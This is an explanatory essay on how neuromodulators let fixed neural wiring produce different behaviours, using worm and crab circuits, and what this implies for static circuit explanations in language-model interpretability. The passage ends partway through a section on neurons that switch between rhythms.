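# Neuromodulation, internal states and the limits of static mechanistic explanation in brains and AI models

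## Brain circuits, neuromodulators and circuits in language models

Neuromodulators are signalling chemicals, such as serotonin and short protein fragments called neuropeptides, that change how nerve cells respond to their other inputs, often across wide areas and for seconds to hours. They are a large part of why an animal with fixed wiring can behave differently at different times. On a surface that runs from cool to warm, a well-fed *C. elegans* roundworm crawls towards the temperature at which it has recently been living. In *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity*, Takeishi, Yeon and colleagues (2020) found that worms with the same neurons and synapses stopped doing this after three hours without food and started again after an hour of feeding.

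An internal state, such as hunger, is a lasting condition of an animal that changes many of its responses at once. Neuroscientists often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a set of connected neurons that together produce it, and working out what each neuron does. A static explanation, which gives each neuron one permanent role, will sometimes be wrong if what a neuron does depends on whether the animal has eaten. Researchers now also use circuits to explain large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is much less clear whether those explanations fail in a similar way when the prompt changes or a developer trains the model further.

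### Neurons, synapses and wiring diagrams

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals, and it passes them on in two main ways. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter into a narrow gap. Receptor proteins on the receiving neuron respond by opening or closing ion channels, which are pores that let charged atoms (ions) through. *Neurotransmitter Receptors and Their Effects* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) explains that whether this excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on which channels the transmitter affects and on the ions around them. A gap junction is simpler because a channel joins the two cells directly, and current flows between them according to the difference in their voltages.

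A connectome, or wiring diagram, is a map of the synaptic connections between the neurons in a nervous system. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph every slice under an electron microscope and trace each cell from one image to the next. The first connectome of a whole nervous system dates from the mid-1980s and covers all 302 neurons of the adult worm C. elegans.

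The images show where the chemical synapses are. Gap junctions are harder to see, and the images don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is at the moment, or how each cell fires without input from other cells. So a connectome is a poor guide to functional connectivity, which here means how strongly activity in one neuron affects another under given conditions. Measuring that requires stimulating or silencing one neuron and observing the other, and the result can differ from what a count of synapses would suggest.

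### Fast transmission and slow modulation

Transmission at a classical synapse takes about a millisecond, crosses tens of nanometres and involves only the two neurons at the contact (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024, *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*). The receptors there are typically ionotropic, which means that the receptor molecule is itself the ion channel, and their effect ends within a few milliseconds.

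Neuromodulators work mostly through metabotropic receptors, which are separate molecules from the channels they affect and act on them through a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. This chain takes longer to start than opening a channel directly, and its effects last much longer, from seconds to minutes and sometimes hours (Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali, 2025, *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*). It can alter how easily the cell fires, move receptors to or from its synapses, and change which genes the cell expresses.

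The chemicals also travel differently. Axons release dopamine from small swellings along their length, and Özçete and colleagues report that only about 1% of these swellings sit against a partner cell as a synapse does. The dopamine diffuses outwards and acts on nearby cells that have receptors for it. Other modulators arrive through the bloodstream from glands or the gut. Electron microscopy doesn't reveal these signalling routes because there is no point of contact to image.

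In the retina, dopamine changes how a circuit works without changing its anatomy. Some retinal cells release it around dawn, and it acts throughout the tissue. Among other effects, it closes gap junctions downstream of the rods, the light-sensing cells that serve night vision, and so reduces the rods' contribution to the signal that leaves the eye. Modulators can also act more selectively than the word "diffuse" suggests. Tang and Trussell (2017) studied the dorsal cochlear nucleus, a part of the brainstem that combines hearing with other senses. They found that serotonin strengthens a neuron's inputs from several senses and weakens the same neuron's inputs from auditory fibres. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a way to adapt a cell's computation to the context.

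Neuromodulation tends to be slow and diffuse, but it isn't always. The same review covers recent evidence that dopamine can appear in "hotspots" less than five micrometres wide that last around a tenth of a second, and that these act through a faster pathway than the background level of dopamine. For explaining a circuit, the feature that distinguishes neuromodulators is that they change how neurons and synapses handle their other signals.

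### The argument that a wiring diagram is not enough

When Eve Marder began her career, the accepted view was that a circuit's connections were hard-wired to produce one predictable pattern of output, according to *Women in Neuroscience*, a set of scientific biographies. Marder studied the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and found that its output pattern changed with the modulators present. The Society for Neuroscience says this work played a large part in showing that modulators can reconfigure a circuit to produce a variety of outputs.

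The point became pressing around 2012, when better microscopes and image analysis had made it feasible to map pieces of mammalian brain. Backers of such projects hoped the maps would reveal how the circuits work. Cornelia Bargmann and Marder, who had both spent their careers on animals whose wiring was already known, explained what to expect. Bargmann, who studies the worm, argued in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that each map encodes several circuits, some active and others latent at any given time. In *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012), Marder called the connectome a "minimal structure" from which the neuromodulatory environment builds the circuits that produce behaviour. The two made the case together in 2013. By then researchers had linked more than 60% of the worm's neuron types to one or more behaviours, but still could not easily predict from the map which connections would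 matter.

The two formulations of 2012 are similar but differ on what modulators do. If modulators select among circuits that the map already contains, each neuron might keep one role and be either in use or out of use. If modulators build the circuit by changing how its neurons fire and how strongly they act on each other, a neuron could stay active throughout and contribute something different each time. The wiring matters in both versions. A minimum structure still rules out some possibilities, and in the worm the map guided the experiments that identified the neurons for behaviours such as recoiling from touch.

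One response was to map the modulators as well. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) mapped the worm's signalling outside synapses, producing a draft network for the monoamines (serotonin, dopamine and their relatives) and a partial one for the neuropeptides. They inferred the links from gene expression, matching cells that express the genes for making each chemical with cells that express its receptors. This fills in a missing layer, but it too is a map of possible signals. Researchers still have to measure which of them are present in a hungry worm at a particular moment.

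### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which a stack of layers then revises step by step.

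Every layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one; how much it takes from each position depends on the text. The MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, then works on each position separately, and its individual units go by the name of neurons. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

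r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) is what attention adds there and m(i) is what the MLP block adds. Since everything goes into one sum, a later layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token. To produce a sentence, software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

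Much of the comparison between language models and brains depends on distinguishing a model's weights from its activations. The weights (or parameters) set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training adjusts them through a very large number of small corrections, and then they stay fixed. The activations are the values that the parts of the network take while it processes a particular text. A new prompt changes the activations but not the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, changes the weights.

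Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron. If anything, the comparison understates the access researchers have, since the weights include the sign and strength of each connection, which a connectome lacks. A language model also has no equivalent of a hormone arriving from elsewhere. In an ordinary run, as Lincroft and colleagues put it, the model has only its trained weights and the text of the prompt. In a conversation, that text includes the earlier turns. Even all these numbers together are not an explanation, so the difficulty of explaining a language model cannot come from gaps in the map.

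### Finding a circuit in a model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The first step is already difficult. Early researchers looked at single neurons, partly following neuroscience, and found that many respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads do too. Some researchers therefore use "features", which are patterns across many neurons that a second, smaller network learns to pick out. Arora and colleagues argue that plain MLP neurons work just as well if measured at the right point.

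A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, of whatever kind, and their connections that is supposed to explain the model's behaviour on some task. The oldest way to test whether a part belongs to the circuit is ablation, which means removing or silencing the part and seeing how the behaviour changes. Worm biologists kill a neuron with a laser. In a language model, researchers replace the part's activation with zero or with its average over many texts.

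Ablation is imprecise because one activation may carry information about the language of the text, its topic and much else, and removing it disrupts them all. Activation patching is more targeted. For example, researchers can run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the information the model needed to tell the two landmarks apart.

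Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour of interest and another, corrupted prompt does not. Copying an activation from the good run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the good one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two heads do the same job in parallel, corrupting either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who uses only the second test will miss both.

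This happens in real models such as the small language model GPT-2. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it answers "Mary", and a group of attention heads called name movers contributes much to that answer. When researchers ablate these heads, backup heads that had contributed little take over. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the behaviour disappears when each group is patched, and the backups scored higher than the name movers, 0.74 to 0.14. It then averaged over runs that held various later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, and the name movers scored higher, 1.16 to 0.60. A head's apparent contribution thus depends on what the rest of the network is doing, although here it was the experimenter who disturbed the network.

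Once researchers have a candidate circuit, the usual test is faithfulness: how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the full model. They keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and compute

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated).

For a task such as choosing between "is" and "are", the score is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 MLP neurons for a faithfulness close to 1 on verb agreement in a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

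A high faithfulness score shows what a circuit can do when everything else is ablated, but not whether the intact model relies on it. Testing that requires removing the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears. A circuit can also score above 1 if it performs the task more strongly than the whole model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores vary widely with seemingly minor choices about how to ablate, so they partly reflect the method. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) suggests this may be because a circuit can score well by working with the artificial values that replace the rest of the network, which might not be how the model computes in normal use.

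Every patching experiment uses a particular set of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results support no conclusion about how the model behaves on other prompts. Arora and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a circuit, in which both the parts and the connections between them can vary with the input.

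## What a static mechanistic explanation claims, and the argument against it

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both describe their goal as finding mechanisms. Philosophers have a fairly exact account of what that involves, and much of it goes back to *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000). The article describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. Explaining a phenomenon means showing how the parts produce it through their arrangement and the timing of their activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most commonly cited characterisations of a mechanism.

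Their main example is the sodium channel, a protein that lets sodium ions into a neuron. Part of the protein is shaped like a corkscrew and carries positive charges. When the voltage inside the cell begins to rise, it repels those charges and turns the corkscrew, which opens a pore. Another part then bends into the pore, and its pattern of charges makes the pore selective for sodium. Sodium flows in and the voltage rises further. Each step makes the next one understandable, and a step that nobody can specify is a gap in the explanation.

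Craver later developed the account for neuroscience in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Anderson (2015), in *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, quotes Craver's description of explanation as "a matter of decomposing systems into their parts" and showing how the organised parts give rise to the phenomenon. Anderson likes the general idea but thinks the formal conditions Craver and the philosopher William Bechtel attached to it are too strict.

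Machamer and colleagues define a function as a role that a part plays in a mechanism, and they dislike saying that a heart "has" the function of pumping blood, as if this were a property like its weight. Mechanisms are regular in that they work in the same way, always or mostly, under the same conditions. A description of a mechanism therefore starts with a set-up, which includes the positions of the parts, the temperature, the acidity and the presence of any chemicals that activate or block the channel. Textbooks tend to leave most of this out and rely on an unspoken "other things being equal". This makes neuromodulators easy to overlook, although the textbook synapse diagram that the article reproduces does include them.

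### Static and state-dependent explanations

A static mechanistic explanation gives each part one role and leaves out the conditions under which the part plays that role. "This neuron makes the animal pull back" and "this attention head copies names" are both static explanations. A state-dependent explanation describes what each part does in each state and what sets the state.

The definition of a mechanism doesn't require explanations to be static, so it would be unfair to attribute the static view to these philosophers. It is more a habit that comes with labelling parts. *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function* (Burnston, 2016) calls the assumption behind this habit absolutism, the view that each part of the brain should be given a single function.

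1. A circuit explanation assigns roles to the parts of a circuit.
2. The wiring stays fixed over the period studied.
3. During that period the animal's behaviour changes, and so do the roles of some parts.
4. So the wiring alone does not fix the roles.
5. An explanation that omits what fixes the roles is incomplete.

The fourth line follows logically from the earlier ones. Suppose the roles r depended only on the wiring W, so that r = g(W) for some rule g. Then the same wiring would always give the same roles. If researchers find two different sets of roles in an animal whose wiring has not changed, no such rule exists, and the roles must also depend on something else, s, so r = g(W, s). We can't tell from this argument what s is. It could be one hormone or a mixture of fifty peptides.

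People can reasonably disagree about the premises. Showing that neurons' roles change while the wiring stays the same is much harder than showing that behaviour does. A hungry worm and a fed worm may behave differently even though every neuron does the same job in both. The premise that the wiring stays fixed is plausible over minutes or hours and less so over weeks, and it also depends on what counts as wiring. The argument works if wiring means a map of connections, such as a connectome, which leaves out the momentary strength of each connection. If wiring included that strength, a modulator that weakened a synapse for ten minutes would change the wiring, and the premise would be false.

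Calling a static explanation incomplete is a weaker claim than calling it false. Machamer and colleagues offer a comparison from molecular biology. In most organisms, cells copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to make protein. Some viruses have no DNA and make protein directly from RNA, while retroviruses copy RNA into DNA, copy that back into RNA, and then make protein. These schemes are equally abstract but differ in scope. The discovery of retroviruses did not make the usual scheme false for bacteria. Similarly, a role that a researcher finds in fed worms can be a true account of fed worms, and it becomes false only if someone takes it to hold in every state. A static explanation leaves it unclear which of these two claims is intended.

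The same article suggests that when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in assumptions about the set-up and not in the proposed mechanism. Researchers should revise part of the mechanism or abandon it only if correcting those assumptions doesn't resolve the failure. If a circuit behaves unexpectedly in hungry animals, researchers may only need to specify that the explanation applies to fed animals, or they may need a new account of what the neurons do.

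### Input, gating, role change and plasticity

Whether a small repair to a static explanation is enough depends on what has varied. In a hypothetical slug with three neurons, S responds to salt, R doubles the signal from S, and M pulls the slug back whenever R's signal is above 5. The static explanation is that R relays the salt signal.

On mildly salty ground, S sends 2, R sends 4 and the slug carries on. On very salty ground, S sends 4, R sends 8 and the slug pulls back. The behaviour differs only because the input differs. R doubles the signal both times, and the static explanation predicts both outcomes correctly.

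Suppose a hormone silences R while the slug is mating. The slug then stays where it is even on very salty ground, so the explanation predicts the wrong behaviour. In this case, called gating, R still relays the salt signal whenever it is active, so the explanation is right about what R does and needs only an added condition for when R is active.

Dry weather is a harder case for the explanation. Suppose dehydration releases a peptide that makes R fire in regular bursts whether or not there is salt. The bursts drive M rhythmically, and the slug crawls. R is as active as ever and the behaviour depends on it, but it now sets the pace of crawling. This is role change, and specifying when R is active won't correct the claim that R relays the salt signal. The explanation must also describe R's other role and what switches R between the two.

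Finally, a slug that spends a month on ground that is salty but harmless might lose the synapses between S and R. It would then stop pulling back, and a new map of its nervous system would show why. This is plasticity, a change in the wiring itself. The old explanation was correct for the old circuit, so this case isn't evidence that one wiring diagram can support several sets of roles.

So only gating and role change threaten a static explanation, and gating threatens it much less. Experimenters can tell the two apart, at least in the slug, by killing R. This makes no difference in a mating slug, because R is already silent, but it stops a dry slug from crawling. They would rule out a mere change of input by comparing the slug's reaction to the same salt in both states. They would rule out plasticity by washing out the peptide and checking whether R goes back to relaying the salt signal.

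Real cases will often be less clear. A modulator might lower R's multiplier from 2 to 1, so that the slug ignores ground where S sends 4 and pulls back only where S sends more than 5. R still has the same role but performs it more weakly. Such graded changes can still matter a great deal when they affect many neurons at once. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (Pessoa, 2024) cites a computer model of motor cortex in which changing only how strongly the neurons respond to their inputs made the same circuit, with the same connection weights, perform substantially different functions.

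How much the roles change also depends on how one describes them. "R drives M" is true of both the normal slug and the dry one. A general enough description can remain true through almost any change, but it explains less about why the slug behaves as it does.

In a language model, a new prompt changes the input and fine-tuning changes the wiring. Even when the weights are fixed, the early part of a conversation can affect how the model handles the later part. For a single attention head, the earlier text may act much like a state, so gating and role change may be possible without any change to the weights. How far the earlier text resembles a state is an open question.

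### Objections

The most natural objection is that neuromodulators and their receptors are parts too. If we add the gland, the peptide and R's receptors to the diagram of the slug, the parts and their organisation again determine what R does. This objection seems correct. The argument shows that wiring alone is not enough, but a larger mechanism could be enough. The larger explanation has to include what R does with and without the peptide, and what releases the peptide, so it is state-dependent.

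Bechtel (2022), in *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing*, points out that philosophers' standard accounts describe what is inside a mechanism and how it is organised, but not how processes outside it control it. A muscle that contracted whenever it had fuel would be useless or dangerous. Muscles contract at the right time because calcium enters the cell and exposes the sites where one protein filament can grip and pull another. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, therefore distinguish production mechanisms, which do work such as moving the body, from control mechanisms, which determine when and how that work is done. Control over when a mechanism works is gating, and control over how it works may include role change. The controlling parts may be far from the circuit, so a researcher who includes only the neurons that share synapses will miss them.

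Pessoa doubts that anyone can enlarge the mechanism enough. When a network fails in a new context, its modeller can always say that it should have included the missing element from the start, but this assumes a complete list of parts. The brain has more than 3,000 types of neuron, and nobody knows in advance which distinctions between them will matter. A region that works as one unit in most contexts may split into two when dopamine reaches it, because only some of its cells have dopamine receptors. Pessoa therefore proposes to let the parts themselves vary. The proposal replaces the ordinary network G = (V, E), with its fixed set of nodes V and connections E, with G(c,t) = (V(c), E(t)), where the nodes depend on the context c and the connections on the time t.

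Combinations make the list longer still. Bechtel notes that mammalian brains use over a hundred peptide transmitters, and that two transmitters released together can have an effect that neither has alone. Even ten modulators, each either present or absent, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible mixtures, and testing the ten one at a time would not show what the mixtures do. A full state-dependent explanation would therefore be very laborious for a mammal, but not impossible in principle. For an animal with 302 neurons, the list of cells is already complete. Pessoa also has a more radical thesis, that living systems keep creating new possibilities that no fixed description could contain, but doesn't ask readers to accept it in full.

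Another objection is that every explanation takes some conditions for granted, so it is unsurprising that static explanations are incomplete. For example, nobody faults an account of the knee-jerk reflex for leaving out oxygen.

Philosophers of causation call a causal relationship stable to the extent that it continues to hold when background conditions change. Woodward, in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argues that generalisations in biology can explain without being laws of nature, but that they must have a kind of stability called invariance. An explanation of behaviour can leave oxygen in the background because it varies little in a healthy animal, whereas hunger varies several times a day while the animal goes on behaving. Hunger also can't be part of the background when the question is why an animal behaves differently when it is hungry, because hunger is then what the explanation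 is about.

This is probably the best objection, because it limits what the argument can establish. An explanation of how fed worms find their preferred temperature may be good enough for someone interested only in fed worms. The omission matters to someone who wants to predict what the worm will do tomorrow, or how it will respond if one of its neurons is silenced. How much it matters depends on how often neurons' roles change within the conditions that person cares about, which has to be measured.

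One can also object that no serious researcher ever believed in fixed roles. Machamer and colleagues already define functions as roles within a mechanism. Burnston goes further and defends contextualism, the view that parts of the brain have distinct functions but that these depend on what else is happening inside or outside the animal. The main example, which Burnston summarises for the website iCog, is MT, a visual area that textbooks describe as the area that represents motion. Yet over 93% of its cells also represent roughly how far away an object is, and many do so when nothing is moving. Burnston therefore pairs functions with contexts (motion in some, depth in others) and leaves the list open. Researchers studying a new context should first assume that the area performs one of its known functions, and add a new one only if that assumption fails.

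An absolutist could reply that MT performs the same computation every time but applies it to different information. Burnston rejects this too, because no single computational model describes everything MT does. Models general enough to cover it all have the same weakness as "R drives M", because they also apply to almost every other brain area and so don't capture what is distinctive about MT.

Contextualism answers the worry that explanations with shifting roles are too loose to be useful, but it doesn't quite give a state-dependent explanation. The contexts in the MT example are combinations of visual features such as colour, depth and movement, so some of the variation may only be a change of input. A list of functions and contexts also doesn't explain what switches the area from one function to another. Burnston recognises this gap, noting that if MT's signals can stand for motion or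 for depth, other areas have to treat them differently at different times, and something in the brain must control this.

### How interpretability researchers have taken this up

The philosophical account applies to language models fairly directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field is "mechanistic" because it looks for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. It holds that finding out what a part does requires looking at what the part contributes to the system's wider behaviour, as well as at its insides. It also rejects the idea that a network has one true set of parts, and argues that researchers should judge a way of dividing it up by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

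Some apparent cases of role change may come from a poor choice of parts. Suppose a neuron in a language model responds to legal language in one set of prompts and to the names of birds in another. The neuron may have changed its role, or it may always have taken part in two separate features, with each set of prompts activating one of them. In the second case, a researcher who used the features as parts would see different inputs activating different features, and no change of role.

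In a survey of what interpretability can learn from neuroscience, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite Marder's finding that modulators can reconfigure a circuit, along with the reverse, that circuits with very different connections can implement the same function. They take these findings as a warning that a component's role may change across tasks, and that a causal link found for one set of inputs may not hold for others.

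They also say the comparison is limited, because biological neurons exchange many chemicals, whereas an artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. Bechtel makes the related point that if brains processed information as artificial networks do, explanations could stop at how the neurons are connected. So the neuroscience is a good reason to check whether roles hold across prompts, but it isn't evidence that they don't.

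The most developed proposal for how to check comes from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They start from the caution that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

- Treat the choice of part (neuron, feature, circuit and so on) as a hypothesis.
- Check that the model uses the information a researcher can read out of it.
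- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Work out how the roles of different parts depend on each other.
- Look for what stays invariant when conditions change, and then reconsider the choice of part.

An ablation experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Killing R changes the behaviour of both the normal slug and the dry slug, so a score that only records whether behaviour changed would count R as important in both and miss the change in its role. The rest of the system may also respond to the damage, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting which downstream quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same. For example, if R relays salt, M's input should rise and fall with S, but in the dry slug it doesn't.

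Their search for invariants is useful because an explanation can fail for individual components and still hold at a higher level. He and colleagues illustrate such levels with a cash register, which adds numbers, may do so in decimal or binary, and may use gears or chips. Replacing the gears with chips would make every statement about gears false but leave the statement about addition true. Hu and colleagues cite evidence of this kind from language models, where a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even when different components carried it out. Similarly, when researchers train several networks to pick out features from the same model, the individual features may differ while the subspaces they occupy (sets of directions in the model's activations) recur.

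Some invariants may be too general to be useful. "It computes a weighted sum" is true of an artificial neuron under every prompt but explains no particular behaviour. Burnston makes the same complaint about the most general models of MT. A useful invariant would be the most specific description that stays true when conditions change. It could even be the rule g by which a state s sets the roles r, since in r = g(W, s) the roles can change while the rule stays the same.

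The conditions that Hu and colleagues discuss are mostly differences between tasks, models or stages of training. None of their examples concerns a state that builds up within a single conversation, but their procedure would apply to one. Researchers would vary the earlier text, keep the current question the same, and test whether each part of the model still performs the operation assigned to it.

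## How neuromodulators change what a fixed circuit does: the crab's stomach rhythms

Crabs and lobsters chew with teeth inside their stomachs. The neurons that control these teeth and the filtering of food afterwards sit in the stomatogastric ganglion, the cluster of about 30 cells that Marder studied. Biologists can recognise each of these neurons from one animal to the next, know how they connect, and can keep the ganglion working for hours in a dish of cold salt water. The ganglion is therefore one of the few circuits in which they can check the hardest premise of the argument against static explanations, that the roles of neurons change while the wiring stays the same.

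### From a receptor to a new firing pattern

A neuron's voltage depends on the currents flowing through its ion channels. The usual model gives the current through one type of channel as

I = G(V − E),

where V is the voltage of the cell, E is the voltage at which this type of channel passes no net current, and G is the conductance, a measure of how easily ions get through. G changes from moment to moment as channels open and close, but it can't exceed a maximum that depends on how many channels the cell has. Models of neurons in the stomatogastric ganglion include about eight types of channel. The balance among them determines whether a cell stays silent, fires steadily (tonic firing) or fires in bursts separated by pauses.

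Neuromodulators shift this balance through receptors that activate a protein inside the cell. The protein raises or lowers the level of a messenger molecule such as cyclic AMP, which sets off reactions that change the maximum conductance of particular channels. Fyon and Drion (2026), in *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate*, switched simulated neurons from tonic firing to bursting by changing only two maximum conductances, one for a potassium channel and one for a calcium channel. They also note that these chains of reactions can converge, as when several modulators of the stomatogastric ganglion act through different receptors but turn on the same inward current.

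Sometimes the change shows only when the cell receives an input. Harris-Warrick, in *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks*, describes an experiment on a neuron called LP. Briefly inhibiting LP normally had no after-effect. After a drug raised the level of cyclic AMP in the cell, the same inhibition caused a pause and then, when it ended, a burst of spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send).

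Modulators also act on synapses, where they can change how much transmitter the sending cell releases or how strongly the receiving cell responds. Together, these effects can alter a synapse's strength more than tenfold. In the stomatogastric ganglion, cells release transmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. Amines such as dopamine can eliminate some connections between these cells and strengthen others.

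### A unit that forgets or remembers

A single equation is enough to show how this kind of change can give a circuit a different function. Suppose a unit with activity x excites itself through a connection of strength w:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(g·w·x)

The first term makes the activity decay. The second feeds the unit's output back to it, and tanh keeps that feedback between −1 and 1. The gain g sets how strongly the unit responds to its input, and it represents the effect of a modulator. The connection strength w stays at 1 throughout.

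When x is small, tanh(g·x) is roughly g·x, so dx/dt is roughly (g − 1)x. At g = 0.5 this is −0.5x, so any activity shrinks and the unit always returns to 0. At g = 2 it is +x, so even slight activity grows until the two terms cancel at x = tanh(2x), which gives resting points at x ≈ 0.96 and x ≈ −0.96. A brief positive input sends the unit to +0.96, where it stays after the input ends, and a strong enough negative input sends it to −0.96. Its state then records which way the last strong input pushed it. The switch between these two behaviors happens at g = 1, where feedback just balances decay.

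At low gain the unit follows its input. If it receives a steady outside input of 0.2, so that the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + tanh(g·(w·x + 0.2)), then at g = 0.5 it settles close to 0.2 and falls back to 0 when the input stops. At high gain it stores the input instead. This is role change, but a map of the circuit would show one unit with one connection of strength 1 in both cases.

Harris-Warrick describes a real neuron that does something similar. A short pulse of current into DG, a neuron of the stomatogastric ganglion, raised its voltage slightly but caused no spikes. After researchers stimulated GPR, a sensory neuron that releases serotonin and acetylcholine, the same pulse made DG fire a long burst that continued after the pulse had ended. Neurons in this condition have two fairly stable levels of activity. A brief excitatory input moves them to the upper level for many seconds,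 and a brief inhibitory one can bring them back down. Motor neurons in the spinal cords of turtles and cats can do the same after researchers apply serotonin or its precursor. *Memory from the dynamics of intrinsic membrane currents* points out that almost all research on learning and memory has concentrated on synaptic strength, although the membrane properties of neurons matter too.

### Several rhythms from one wiring diagram

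The ganglion produces two main rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which filters food and moves it through the back of the stomach, runs continuously and repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth, occurs in episodes and takes 10 to 20 seconds per cycle. Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025) report in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* that 22 of the ganglion's 26 neurons take part in one or both rhythms in the crab *Cancer borealis*.

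Biologists know the pyloric circuit best. It has 14 neurons of six types in lobsters, and all its chemical synapses are inhibitory. Gap junctions join a neuron called AB to two called PD, and these three fire together as the pacemaker. Their burst silences a neuron called LP and a group called PY. When the burst ends, LP recovers and fires first, PY follows, and the pacemaker starts the next cycle.

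Early models did not reproduce this pattern, even with the complete wiring diagram. They treated each neuron as firing whenever its input passes a threshold, but the real neurons respond very differently from one another to identical stimuli. All 14 can also produce bursts without any synaptic input under the right conditions. Models improved once they included these properties, but only for a specified set of conditions.

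Harris-Warrick and colleagues tested how modulators affect the pyloric rhythm in a dissected ganglion. The rhythm was strong when the nerve from other ganglia, which carries many modulators, was intact. Blocking that nerve usually stopped the rhythm and left the cells silent or firing steadily. Adding dopamine, serotonin or octopamine (a relative of adrenaline found in invertebrates) to the dish could then restart it. The rhythm's speed, the set of active neurons and their relative timing differed among the three modulators.

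To see where the differences came from, the researchers isolated single neurons by killing the others or blocking their synapses. Dopamine made one type of neuron burst, silenced two types and made the rest fire steadily. So even in a circuit of 14 cells, you can't infer dopamine's effect on one neuron from its effect on another. The neuron that burst, AB, had no rhythm when isolated. All three amines gave it one, at different speeds, which accounts for much of the difference between the circuit's three rhythms.

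The two silenced types are straightforward cases of gating. AB is harder to classify, because the amines could be said either to switch on its pacemaking or to give it an ability it lacked. The change in role is clearer in PD's effect on another neuron, IC. An inhibitory chemical synapse and a weak gap junction both connect the two. Dopamine weakens the chemical synapse, so the gap junction dominates and IC's voltage rises when PD's does. Octopamine strengthens the chemical synapse, so IC's voltage falls when PD's rises. The description "PD inhibits IC" therefore holds only for octopamine. A more detailed description would make the change look smaller, since each connection keeps its sign and only their relative strength varies, but predicting PD's effect on IC would still require knowing which modulator is present.

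Neurons that don't respond to a modulator can still change its effect. A peptide called proctolin makes one pyloric neuron oscillate but has no effect on three others joined to it by gap junctions. Through these electrical connections, the three neurons slow the oscillating cell and, with it, the whole rhythm.

Adding a large dose of a single chemical to a dish is arguably unnatural. Over 100 nerve fibres enter the ganglion from elsewhere, and researchers had identified 12 transmitters in them when Harris-Warrick wrote. The living ganglion is therefore exposed to a changing mixture in which each modulator probably plays a small part. To address this, researchers stimulated the GPR neurons to release their own serotonin. This serotonin also had markedly different effects on different cells, much as it did when added to the dish. These experiments establish that the circuit can produce several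 rhythms without any change in its anatomy, but they are weaker evidence about which of these rhythms a lobster uses, and when.

### Neurons that change rhythms

Other experiments showed individual neurons leaving one rhythm and joining another. For the argument about roles, it matters whether such a neuron helps produce the new rhythm or only fires in time with it. If it only follows, its timing has changed, but the neurons that generate the rhythm could generate it without that neuron.

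Hooper and Moulins reported the first well-known case in 1989, showing that sensory input could switch a lobster neuron from the pyloric network to another network that drives a different part of the foregut. The input changed the neuron's membrane properties, so the cell lost much of its ability to sustain bursts and came under the other network's control. This is more than gating, because the neuron remains active and responds to its inputs differently. Its contribution to behaviour also changes, because it is a motor neuron and its muscle now contracts at different times. But the experiment is weaker evidence that the neuron took on a new role in generating a rhythm.

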